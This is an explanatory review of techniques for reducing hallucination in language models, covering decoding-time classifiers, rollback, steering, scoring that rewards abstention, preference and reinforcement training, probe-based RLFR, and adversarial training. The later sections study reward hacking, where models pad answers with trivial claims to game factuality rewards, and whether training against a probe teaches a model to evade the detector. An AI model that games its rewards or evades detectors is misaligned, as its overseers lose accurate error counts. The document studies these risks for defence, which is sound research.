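In "King Charles was born in the Buckingham Palace", for example, the software would look ahead at "Buckingham" but not at "Palace", which follows almost automatically. When Li and colleagues instead applied the classifier at every token in a development test, the share of prompts that got an answer fell from 49% to 16%, because a long answer gave the classifier many chances to reject something.

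The classifiers were trained on general trivia questions and tested on 500 biographies written by Falcon-7B, an older open model. The baseline was SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other samples from the same model.

| Method | Claims supported | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | Tokens processed per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 25.4% | 100% | 15.2 | 7.8 |
| Beam search | 29.9% | 94.2% | 11.7 | 53.4 |
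| SelfCheckGPT | 32.6% | 66.9% | 15.3 | 298.5 |
| First classifier only | 30.3% | 71.7% | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Lookahead only | 30.9% | 75.4% | 14.0 | 51.6 |
| Both parts of HalluCana | 36.0% | 56.3% | 14.4 | 47.1 |

Beam search tracks several candidate texts and picks the most probable one, without judging their accuracy. Lookahead alone scored only one point higher than beam search and answered fewer prompts, though its answers were longer. Much of HalluCana's improvement comes from declining prompts. Multiplying the averages in the table suggests HalluCana wrote about a quarter fewer supported claims than ordinary generation and about half as many unsupported ones.

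Li and colleagues say that HalluCana improves quality "by up to 2.5x" on their own index, which combines accuracy, length and the share of prompts answered. They also say it uses less than a sixth of the compute that SelfCheckGPT does. HalluCana still processes about six times as many tokens per claim as ordinary generation.

### Rolling back with DSVD

In *DSVD*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) let the model make a mistake and then undo it. They argue that errors are easier to recognise than to predict. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a probe had an AUC of 0.65 without the answer and 0.87 with it. On TriviaQA, the AUCs were 0.68 and 0.76.

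Their probe combines small classifiers on all of the model's layers. To train it, they had the model answer questions with known answers. For each wrong answer, a program found the position where the model would have been most likely to write the correct answer, and labelled the token there as the error. This method avoids web searches, but it only works for questions with a known answer.

If the probe gives any of the last ten tokens a hallucination score above 0.5, the software deletes ten tokens. It then generates five alternative continuations of 20 tokens and ranks them by

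score = Σ [log p − 0.1 × log z],

where p is the probability of each token and z is its hallucination score. The second term favours low-risk tokens, but only mildly. With equal probabilities, a token with z = 0.05 scores 0.28 more than one with z = 0.8. The riskier token wins if it is about a third more probable.

Guo and colleagues tested DSVD on biographies and removed parts of it to see what those parts contributed. The figures are percentages of supported claims.

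| Model | Ordinary generation | Rollback triggered by token probabilities | Probe-triggered rollback, ranking by probability alone | Full DSVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.6 | 31.2 | 33.1 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.9 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6 | 25.1 | 26.9 | 28.1 |

The probe was a better trigger than token probabilities, but the full method gained only 0.7 to 2.5 points. Results varied more on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers rose from 36.9% to 56.3% for Llama 2 and by less than three points for Llama 3, but fell slightly for Qwen. DSVD is fast enough for a real-time check. It added about 5% to the time per token when nothing triggered a rollback and about 20% with ten rollbacks.

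Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DSVD depends on what the model already knows, and suggest adding an external knowledge base. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) describes a stricter rollback for image descriptions, which blocks the rejected object and its synonyms before the model continues. This can remove a dog that isn't in the picture from the description, but if a wrong birthplace is blocked, the model can still guess another town. *Token-Guard* also regenerates text that fails an internal check, and scores the risk of each candidate fragment.

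### Steering the choice of tokens

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) change the ranking of tokens before the model writes them. Their method, DESCAPE, uses the part of the model that contributes most to recalling facts. Earlier research had linked factual recall to components called MLPs. To find which layers' MLPs mattered most, Ryu and colleagues switched them off in groups of neighbouring layers and measured how much the probability of known correct answers fell. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 12 to 18 mattered most.

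The signal for a possible next token is

δ = log(probability with these components) − log(probability without them).

Ryu and colleagues found that δ is near zero for words such as "the" and higher for names and numbers. Very high values were more common for hallucinated tokens than for correct ones. DESCAPE therefore adds 0.3 to a token's score if δ is between 0.5 and 3, and subtracts half the excess if δ is above 3.

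For example, suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.4. Without the selected components, the first token's probability falls to 0.1, which gives δ = ln 4, or 1.39, and the token gets the bonus of 0.3. The second token's probability falls to 0.01, which gives δ = ln 40, or 3.69, and the token gets a penalty of 0.34, so DESCAPE ranks it below the first.

Computing δ directly would require running the model twice, so a small probe estimates it from one run. With the probe, generation takes 10% longer than usual. When the real value was in the penalty range, the estimate was also in that range about 70% of the time.

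In one example, Llama without DESCAPE named Finland as the Northern European country with the best school test scores since 2015. With DESCAPE, it gave the correct answer, Estonia. Results across whole datasets were uneven. In biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 47.1% to 67.2% for Llama, but by less than one percentage point for Mistral and Qwen. On TruthfulQA, Llama's answers became more informative but slightly less truthful.

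Even Llama's 20-point gain may come largely from other parts of the system. In a 100-example pilot by Ryu and colleagues, the same procedure scored 57.8 with the bonus and penalty switched off and 61.6 with both on. The pilot is small, but it suggests that δ itself adds about four points. DESCAPE also doesn't distinguish facts the model failed to retrieve from facts it never learned.

#### Retests of steering methods

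Ryu and colleagues also retested DoLa, SLED, END and ActLCD, four methods from other researchers that adjust token probabilities by comparing the model's layers. The table gives the share of supported claims in biographies for these methods and for Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own complete answer.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
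| Ordinary generation | 47.1 | 47.0 | 40.7 |
| Beam search | 44.9 | 48.2 | 41.4 |
| Self-Refine | 50.7 | 47.8 | 44.0 |
| DoLa | 47.3 | 45.6 | 28.6 |
| SLED | 49.3 | 45.0 | 39.1 |
| END | 37.2 | 21.6 | 38.3 |
| ActLCD | 43.2 | 46.7 | 40.9 |
| DESCAPE | 67.2 | 47.9 | 40.8 |

The four retested methods beat ordinary generation in only 3 of 12 cases, by at most 2.2 points. Self-Refine improved all three models, but in a speed test on TruthfulQA it took seven times as long as ordinary generation. The methods did somewhat better on other tasks. For instance, ActLCD scored highest of all the methods when Llama answered trivia questions.

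Guo and colleagues had similar results in 2025. DoLa changed the share of supported claims by less than one point on each of their three models. Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts activations in a direction associated with true statements, lowered that share by 10 points for Llama 2 and by about 5 for Llama 3. Scores from the two papers are not directly comparable, because the same Qwen model without any intervention scored 25.6 in one and 40.7 in the other.

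Both retests come from researchers promoting a competing method, who had more reason to tune their own method than the ones they retested. Ryu and colleagues did not include HalluCana or DSVD, so their comparison is not an independent check on either.

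## Training a model to hallucinate less

Most of the methods so far leave the model's weights alone, so the model is as likely to invent a birthplace in its next answer as in its last. Training changes the weights, and it can lower the hallucination rate in three ways. The model can learn more facts, make fewer claims it has no basis for, or repair errors in its own text. A single score doesn't show which of these happened, as a hypothetical test of 100 questions illustrates.

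| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or withdrawn | Correct share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Knows more | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% |
| Claims less | 35 | 20 | 45 | 64% |
| Corrects itself | 45 | 20 | 35 | 69% |

Each trained model gives half as many wrong answers as before, so "50% fewer hallucinations" would describe all of them. But the model that claims less also stopped giving five correct answers. The model that corrects itself replaced five wrong answers with correct ones and withdrew another fifteen wrong answers.

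Teaching a model more facts after its main training can also make it hallucinate more. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues in which training on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. Most of the methods below serve the other two aims.

### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that training and testing both push models towards confident guesses. The argument has four premises:

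1. Even if the training text contains no errors, a model that fits it well will state some falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern.
2. Later training could remove many of these falsehoods, because a model can decline to answer.
3. Most benchmarks give no credit for declining, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention.
4. Developers choose models and training methods by their benchmark scores, so guessing survives.

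#### Errors from error-free text

The first premise rests on a theorem that links writing to sorting. Suppose a tester collects statements, half of them from the training text and half picked at random from all plausible errors. The tester sorts them with the model's own probabilities. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let m be the share of statements that this test sorts wrongly, and |V| the number of valid statements. Then

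error rate of the model's text ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up.

For example, suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the test labels every date an error. Its only mistake is on the true date, which makes up half the test, so m is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the error rate of a model that picks a date at random.

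The proof starts from the fact that 2m equals the share of valid text below the threshold plus the share of errors above it. The errors above the threshold each have a probability of more than 1/|E|, so their share is at most the total probability the model gives them. The share of valid text below the threshold exceeds the probability the model gives to all text there by at most δ. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and errors make up the rest. Adding these up gives the bound.

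Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler rule for facts without a pattern. A calibrated model's error rate is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This approximation is close only with a lot of training data, because the exact bound is lower by (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The difference is 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion.

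The theorem applies to calibrated models. Ordinary next-token training pushes δ towards zero, because if a model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions.

The theory's definition of truth is a weaker point. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that belongs to the source of the training text. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that Wikipedia lacks, even something true. The 2025 theorem allows any definition of error but assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text repeats many myths, and Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on it to have higher error rates.

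The bound also applies only to models that have just finished their first round of training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

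#### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model can expect a higher score if it guesses whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its grading guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

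The team later revised the paper for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The revision compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the short factual questions that Obeso and colleagues used to test abstention. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

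The fourth premise has the least evidence. The comparison shows that the model that hallucinates more can score higher on accuracy, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from developers pursuing accuracy. A company can report accuracy publicly and still train its models with a different reward. OpenAI itself takes the milder position that evaluations encourage guessing but don't directly cause hallucinations.

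A search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores at least as well as an abstention. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory fits single questions better than long answers, since it counts a biography with one false claim as an error, the same as a biography with twenty.

### Scoring that makes abstention pay

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state what a mistake costs. The instructions name a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

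p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering pays exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with 80% confidence is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and one with 70% confidence is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

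| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Earlier versions of the American SAT penalized wrong answers, and India's engineering entrance exam has done so too. Telling the model the penalty is new. One model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often will score higher on some benchmarks and one that usually answers will score higher on others, depending on the penalty the graders chose. Kalai and colleagues call questions that state the penalty "open rubric".

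Researchers tested whether open rubrics, which state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The method has a model answer a question twice and then judge whether the two answers agree. If they do, the model gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers tried this on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary scoring, the method reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under open rubrics, it improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

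The result at a penalty of 0 needs careful interpretation because the method worked differently there, with the model picking the better of its two answers and never abstaining. The experiment also tested how scores rank a method and didn't train any model.

Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the instructions told them when to abstain. A model that never answered would have scored higher. Stating the penalty is therefore not enough to make current models abstain when they should, because they are too confident.

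Developers can use the same points as a training reward, but the benefit depends on how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 obscure questions correctly but can't tell which ones. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, answering everything scores 30 − 70 × 3 = −180, and declining everything scores 0. Training would teach the model to decline them all, which removes 70 wrong answers and 30 correct ones. Confident errors are harder to remove with this reward because the model's confidence in them is above the threshold for answering.

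### Training on corrected answers

Kang and colleagues proposed also using EVER, their system that checks and repairs each sentence before the model writes the next, to produce training data. The developer pairs the model's original text with EVER's corrected version and trains the model to prefer the corrected one. The model can then answer without the slow checks.

A common method for training on such pairs is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For each pair, it compares the model in training with a copy from before the training. The loss is

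−ln σ(β × [ln(p₁/q₁) − ln(p₂/q₂)]),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The probability of the corrected text is p₁ for the current model and q₁ for the old copy, and p₂ and q₂ are the same for the original text. The constant β sets how strongly the loss reacts to a change. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the model becomes twice as likely to write the corrected text and half as likely to write the original, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63.

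These pairs mix the three aims. In the EVER example about the gymnast Shin Jea-hwan, one correction replaced a wrong birth date with the right one, and another removed an unsupported story about circus performers. Removing the story teaches the model to leave out claims it can't support, a habit that could carry over to other people's biographies. Correcting the date teaches it only a single fact about one gymnast. It also trains the model to state something it may never have learned, and that kind of training increased hallucination in Gekhman's experiments.

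Preference training seems better suited to popular falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues credit DPO and related methods with making models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The model's training data usually contains the truth as well as the falsehood, so preference training only has to change which one the model writes.

### Rewards for factual answers

Reinforcement learning needs no corrected text. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In the formula that *Only Say What You Know* gives, training maximises the average of

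r − β × KL,

where r is the reward and KL measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the original. The penalty makes it costly to earn the reward by writing strange or broken text.

The reward can come from any checker that returns a number. *Only Say What You Know* compares its method with two rewards from 2025. One extends VeriScore with terms for detail and relevance. The other compares the answer with retrieved evidence and returns only pass or fail.

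Some of the largest gains reported in 2026 come from a task where the reward model has all the evidence. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a system that compresses long records of user behaviour and answers questions about them. During training, a reward model checked each answer against the uncompressed record for invented details, omissions, wrong dates and faulty reasoning, and scored how complete the answer was. On 1,000 test questions, the share of answers with invented details fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and the share of fully correct answers rose from 56% to 90%.

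Completeness stayed nearly the same at 91.5%, although slightly more answers missed something, so the model didn't achieve this by refusing to answer. A different, stronger model graded the test and agreed well with human graders (a kappa of 0.72 to 0.91, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But these numbers measure faithfulness to a record that contains the answer, while a reward for open factual questions has to rely on whatever a search finds.

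Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make it hallucinate more, which is consistent with the argument about guessing. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) cites studies in which reasoning models did better on their tasks but hallucinated more than comparable models without such training. It also cites a 2025 paper that called a side effect of reinforcement learning the "hallucination tax".

### Earning the reward without becoming more accurate

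In reinforcement learning, a model can often raise a factuality reward more easily by changing the number of claims it makes than by getting more of them right. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives an example. A simple reward penalises the model by the fraction of its claims that are hallucinated. The model can lower this fraction without correcting any errors by adding many true statements of little value, such as "patients should follow their doctor's advice".

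The hypothetical example below compares four answers under different rewards. The combined score, which Song and colleagues used for VeriScore, balances the share of claims that are supported against coverage. The target here is 10 supported claims.

| Answer | Supported share | Pass or fail | Combined score | Combined score without trivial claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 8 useful true claims, 2 false | 0.80 | Fail | 0.80 | 0.80 |
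| Shortened: 2 useful true claims | 1.00 | Pass | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Padded: the original plus 30 trivial true claims | 0.95 | Fail | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Improved: 9 useful true claims, 1 false | 0.90 | Fail | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The improved answer has a lower supported share than both the shortened and the padded answers. Padding can't raise a pass-or-fail reward, but this reward favours the shortened answer even more, since every extra claim is another chance to fail. Adding a target for the number of claims removes the shortened answer's advantage, but the padded answer still scores highest. The improved answer scores highest only in the last column.

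That column requires a way to decide which claims are trivial. The detail and relevance terms in the VeriScore-based reward are one attempt to do this. *Baichuan-M3* replaces the simple ratio with a weighted penalty, and scales the penalty according to how well the answer does the medical task. *From Refuse to Richness* lists the information that a good answer to each question should contain, using a reference document when there is one. Padding earns nothing because it isn't on the list. Each remedy adds another judgement to the reward, usually by a language model, and the model being trained can learn to exploit mistakes in that judgement as well.

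### RLFR: rewarding a model for repairing its errors

A reward that runs a web search for every claim is also expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replace the search with probes, which estimate from a model's activations whether a claim is false. Their method, RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), trains a model to repair its own hallucinations. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. They tested RLFR on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google.

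1. Gemma writes a long answer to a prompt that calls for many details.
2. One probe marks the entities in the answer, and a second estimates the probability that each is a hallucination. The software acts if the estimate is at least 0.7.
3. In a separate context, the software presents the text as a student's work and tells Gemma that a grader doubts the entity. Gemma decides to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short continuation to match.
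4. A third probe scores corrections, and a fourth scores retractions.
5. Gemma makes 32 attempts for each doubtful entity, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average.

The trained model can repair an answer while writing it. The software inserts the chosen continuation after the doubtful entity, and the model continues from there. In one test answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model began to describe a raid on a logging operation. The software then inserted a correction stating that there had been no such raid and that the government had seized company records.

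#### Labels and rewards

The probes learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini label almost 5 million entities in Gemma's answers to prompts from LongFact++, a question set by Obeso and colleagues. Gemini marked 23% of the entities as unsupported. It also graded the corrections and retractions that Gemma wrote for these errors before Gemma was trained to hallucinate less. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, and 73% failed to address it. Retraction was easier, and 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

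A plain reward would therefore have taught Gemma to retract everything. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues capped the reward for a retraction at about two thirds of the reward for a correction, and adjusted it during training to aim for 60 corrections to every 40 retractions. Unreadable text earned −0.2, while vague text and decisions to maintain the claim earned zero.

The probes made the training affordable. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost at least $344,000 in search fees alone. In an earlier version of the project, they tried a cheaper judge, using Gemma's own written grades as the reward, but the trained model hallucinated more than before.

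#### What the 58% consists of

Prasad and colleagues report that RLFR reduces hallucinations by 58%. The table breaks this down, with averages from the three runs they published.

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Reduction, in percentage points of the original count |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, no repairs inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
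| Same answers, not counting repaired claims | 7.4 | 13 |

Without the probes, the model achieves only the first 10 points. It made as many claims as before, about 63 per answer, so the gain didn't come simply from making fewer claims.

The largest part, 35 points, comes from the model making fewer new errors after it reads a few corrections in its own answer. This is some of the best evidence for repairing text during generation, because a correction added at the end could not have this effect. Part of the effect may come from the model making fewer claims, as the number fell from 63.4 to 59.1. If every missing claim had been a hallucination, that would explain 4.3 of the 6.2 errors that disappeared at this stage.

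The last 13 points come from the repairs. A repaired claim counts as removed, although the reader still sees the false statement followed by its correction. The figure is also net of mistaken repairs. On average, each answer had 3.1 successful repairs and 0.9 true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged and the model then withdrew or changed. Gemma kept more than a third of wrongly flagged true claims before training and almost none afterwards, probably because keeping a claim never earned a reward.

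The monitor caught 56% of the hallucinations in these answers. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Overall, it corrected about one hallucination in eight, retracted one in five and left two thirds as they were. In about 3% of answers, the repairs derailed the text. In the Silverthorne answer, for example, the model later said it had never heard of the case, then repeatedly described it and retracted the description.

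#### How much the training contributed

Inserting repairs into the text helps even if the model hasn't been trained to write them. The next table compares several versions, all with the same monitor and with repairs inserted.

| Version of Gemma | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 31% |
| Trained to imitate examples of repairs | 39% |
| RLFR, one attempt per repair | 57% |
| RLFR, best of 32 attempts per repair | 58% |

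More than half of the headline figure thus doesn't require reinforcement learning. Imitating examples added 8 points, though Prasad and colleagues ran that version only once. RLFR added 26 points. Choosing the best of 32 attempts added only about one more point, and it multiplies the computation for each repair.

Training changed the model's general ability little. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's, and the largest drop was from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU. In a blind comparison of answers without repairs, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

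The main weakness of these results is that Gemini made the training labels and also graded the final test, using the same instructions and tools. If it tends to reject true claims about obscure people, for example, the probes learn to flag such claims, the model learns to withdraw them, and each withdrawal counts as a success on the test. An independent grader would make the test better. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and checked more than 500 examples by hand with their own web searches, but they don't give an error rate for Gemini's labels.

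### Whether training on a detector teaches evasion

Another risk of using a probe as a reward is that the model may learn to change its activations so that the probe misses its errors, instead of learning to make fewer errors. This would be worse than no training, because the operator would lose a working detector and see the number of detected errors fall even if the model made as many as before.

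RLFR's main safeguard is a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The model in training writes a repair, the frozen copy reads it, and the probes use only the frozen copy's activations. The model in training can change those activations only through the words it writes. Other parts of the reward require the text to be readable and specific, which rules out strings of odd words that happen to score well. Of the probes, only the two that grade repairs supply the reward, never the two that detect hallucinations.

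The published results show little sign of evasion. Gemini's grades for the repairs improved along with the probes' scores, which wouldn't happen if the model had only learned to fool the probes. Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations, and the probes selected repairs about as well as they did on the frozen copy's. The detection probes kept working too, catching 62% of the original model's hallucinations and 61% of the trained model's when no repairs were inserted. With inserted repairs, the figure fell from 62% to 56%. That drop could be mild evasion, or the remaining errors may be harder to detect.

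Even when the probe reads a frozen copy's activations, the model could still learn to evade it by writing false corrections in a style that the probe scores as reliable, such as precise dates in a confident tone. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in their experiment, the model found it easier to learn to repair errors than to evade the probe. They think this could plausibly change with further optimisation and call for more research. Their training ran for only 360 steps on one mid-sized model. A developer who trained for longer would have to keep testing the probe against fresh labels from another source, because the probe's own scores would look excellent even if the model had learned to evade it.

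## What adversarial training against hallucination means

RLFR trains a model on errors that turn up in its ordinary answers, whereas in adversarial training a person or an algorithm searches for inputs on which the current model fails. The developer trains the model on those inputs, then the search starts again on the improved model. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers, which can mistake one object for another after a change to the picture that a person would hardly notice. Its use against hallucination is newer, and people apply the name to several different procedures.

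### The worst-case formula

The standard definition comes from Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Training looks for the weights θ that

minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an input, y is the correct output and δ is a change to the input. S is the set of permitted changes, and the loss L is high when the model gives the correct output a low probability. For each input, the adversary picks the permitted change that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst losses. If no change is permitted, the formula describes ordinary training.

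Suppose S contains three wordings of one question, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the answer "1867". The table compares two hypothetical models.

| Wording | Model A, p | Model A, loss | Model B, p | Model B, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In what year was Marie Curie born? | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| What is Marie Curie's year of birth? | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Marie Curie's life began in which year? | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

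Ordinary training on the first wording selects model A. Adversarial training selects model B, because its worst loss is 0.51 and model A's is 2.30. However, model B does slightly worse on the usual wording. Real systems show the same trade-off. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports that adding adversarial training to a model that describes images raised its caption score from 41.6 to 43.5 on images altered by a strong attack, but lowered it from 96.1 to 92.1 on ordinary images.

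The developer has to supply the correct output, and the permitted changes to the input must leave that output correct. This is easy with images. Malik and colleagues let no pixel change by more than 4/255 of the brightness range during training, and a picture of a truck still shows a truck after such a change. Text has no comparable limit. Changing one character in "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903?" to make the year 1904 changes the answer. Two questions with hardly a word in common can also mean the same thing.

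Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, therefore accept most rewordings only if a language model judges that the original and reworded questions imply each other. This test is too slow for search methods that produce thousands of candidates, so those methods use a faster similarity score during the search and apply the strict test at the end.

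### Training compared with inference

The phrase "adversarial training at inference time" combines two stages that are normally separate. Training changes a model's weights, while inference runs the trained model with its weights fixed. During inference, a system can question the model, add noise to its input or correct its activations, but none of this trains the model.

Malik and colleagues tested one such defence, adding random noise to each image before the model read it. This restored much of the accuracy lost to an attack, because the noise disrupts the attacker's finely tuned change but leaves the picture recognisable. It helped even against an attacker who took random noise into account, though the result does not extend to an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so the noise did little to correct mistakes that occur without an attack.

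Developers can sometimes train a correction into a model instead of applying it every time the model answers. Activation steering, which shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction, is normally applied during each answer. In *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained part of a single layer to produce the same effect without steering, and report roughly 30% to 40% less hallucination on several sets of short questions. CASAL is not adversarial training, because it involves no adversary.

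Test-time training is the exception to the division between training and inference, because it updates the weights on each new input. The update needs an error signal, but a factual question doesn't come with its answer. A system could reward agreement among the model's own answers, but that would reinforce any false answer the model gives every time.

### Training on altered images

Image models offer some of the most direct tests, because the picture itself settles whether a claim about it is true. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, trained three models that answer questions about pictures:

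1. The model correctly answers a question such as "Is there a truck in the image?"
2. An algorithm alters the pixels slightly until the answer flips.
3. Training compares the question's text with both versions of the image, using the lists of numbers that the model computes for each. It makes the text more similar to the original image and less similar to the altered one.
4. A second loss, computed on the original images only, preserves the model's ability to write correct answers.

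The loss in the third step is

−ln [ exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)) ],

where s₁ is the text's similarity to the original image, s₂ is its similarity to the altered one and τ is a constant. With τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.69 when the two similarities are equal, 0.31 when s₁ is higher by 0.1 and 0.05 when it is higher by 0.3.

The worst-case formula would also train the model to answer correctly on the altered image, but Xu and colleagues use that image only as a contrast. The careful pairing seems to matter, because they got unsatisfactory results when they paired each picture with a random, unrelated one. Those pairs differ in too many ways for the model to learn which features belong to the truck.

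They tested the models on POPE. *Robust CLIP* (2024) explains that POPE consists of questions about whether a given object is in a picture, and that the only accepted answers are "Yes" and "No". Its "adversarial" questions are about absent objects that often appear beside the ones in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows a plate. They are called adversarial because the objects often occur together, and nobody chose them to defeat a particular model.

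The table gives results for that part. Its figures for absent objects are calculated from the published accuracy and the share of present objects recognised, given equal numbers of present and absent objects.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | "Yes" to absent objects, before | "Yes" to absent objects, after | "Yes" to present objects, before | "Yes" to present objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
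| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 77.9% | 84.1% | 35% | 22% | 91.1% | 90.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 70.0% | 77.1% | 39% | 17% | 79.1% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 86.4% | 87.7% | 5% | 10% | 77.8% | 85.2% |

Accuracy rose in all three models, but for different reasons. LLaVA invented fewer objects and overlooked hardly any more real ones. MiniGPT-4 invented far fewer but also overlooked more real ones, so part of its gain came from saying "No" more often. Qwen, the newest model, recognised more real objects but invented about twice as many as before, and the same thing happened in the other two parts of POPE. Xu and colleagues count both kinds of mistake as hallucination, which is reasonable, since "there is no truck" can also be false. But for an operator who mainly wants to prevent invented objects, the training made Qwen worse.

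Poor vision causes some of these mistakes. When Xu and colleagues blurred the input in various ways or gave the model a weaker image encoder (the component that turns a picture into numbers), average accuracy fell from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%. A stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%. Better vision can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthplace.

#### Does resistance to attacks reduce ordinary hallucinations?

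Malik and colleagues replaced CLIP, the usual image encoder, with encoders that had already been adversarially trained on a large scale to resist attacks. They then measured hallucination on ordinary pictures with POPE, using F1 scores, which account for both invented and overlooked objects.

| Image encoder | Average F1 on POPE |
|---|---|
| CLIP, no adversarial training | 86.4 |
| FARE, an earlier robust encoder | 77.1 |
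| Sim-CLIP, an earlier robust encoder | 74.3 |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 83.4 |
| Large-scale robust encoder, plus adversarial training of the language model | 84.8 |

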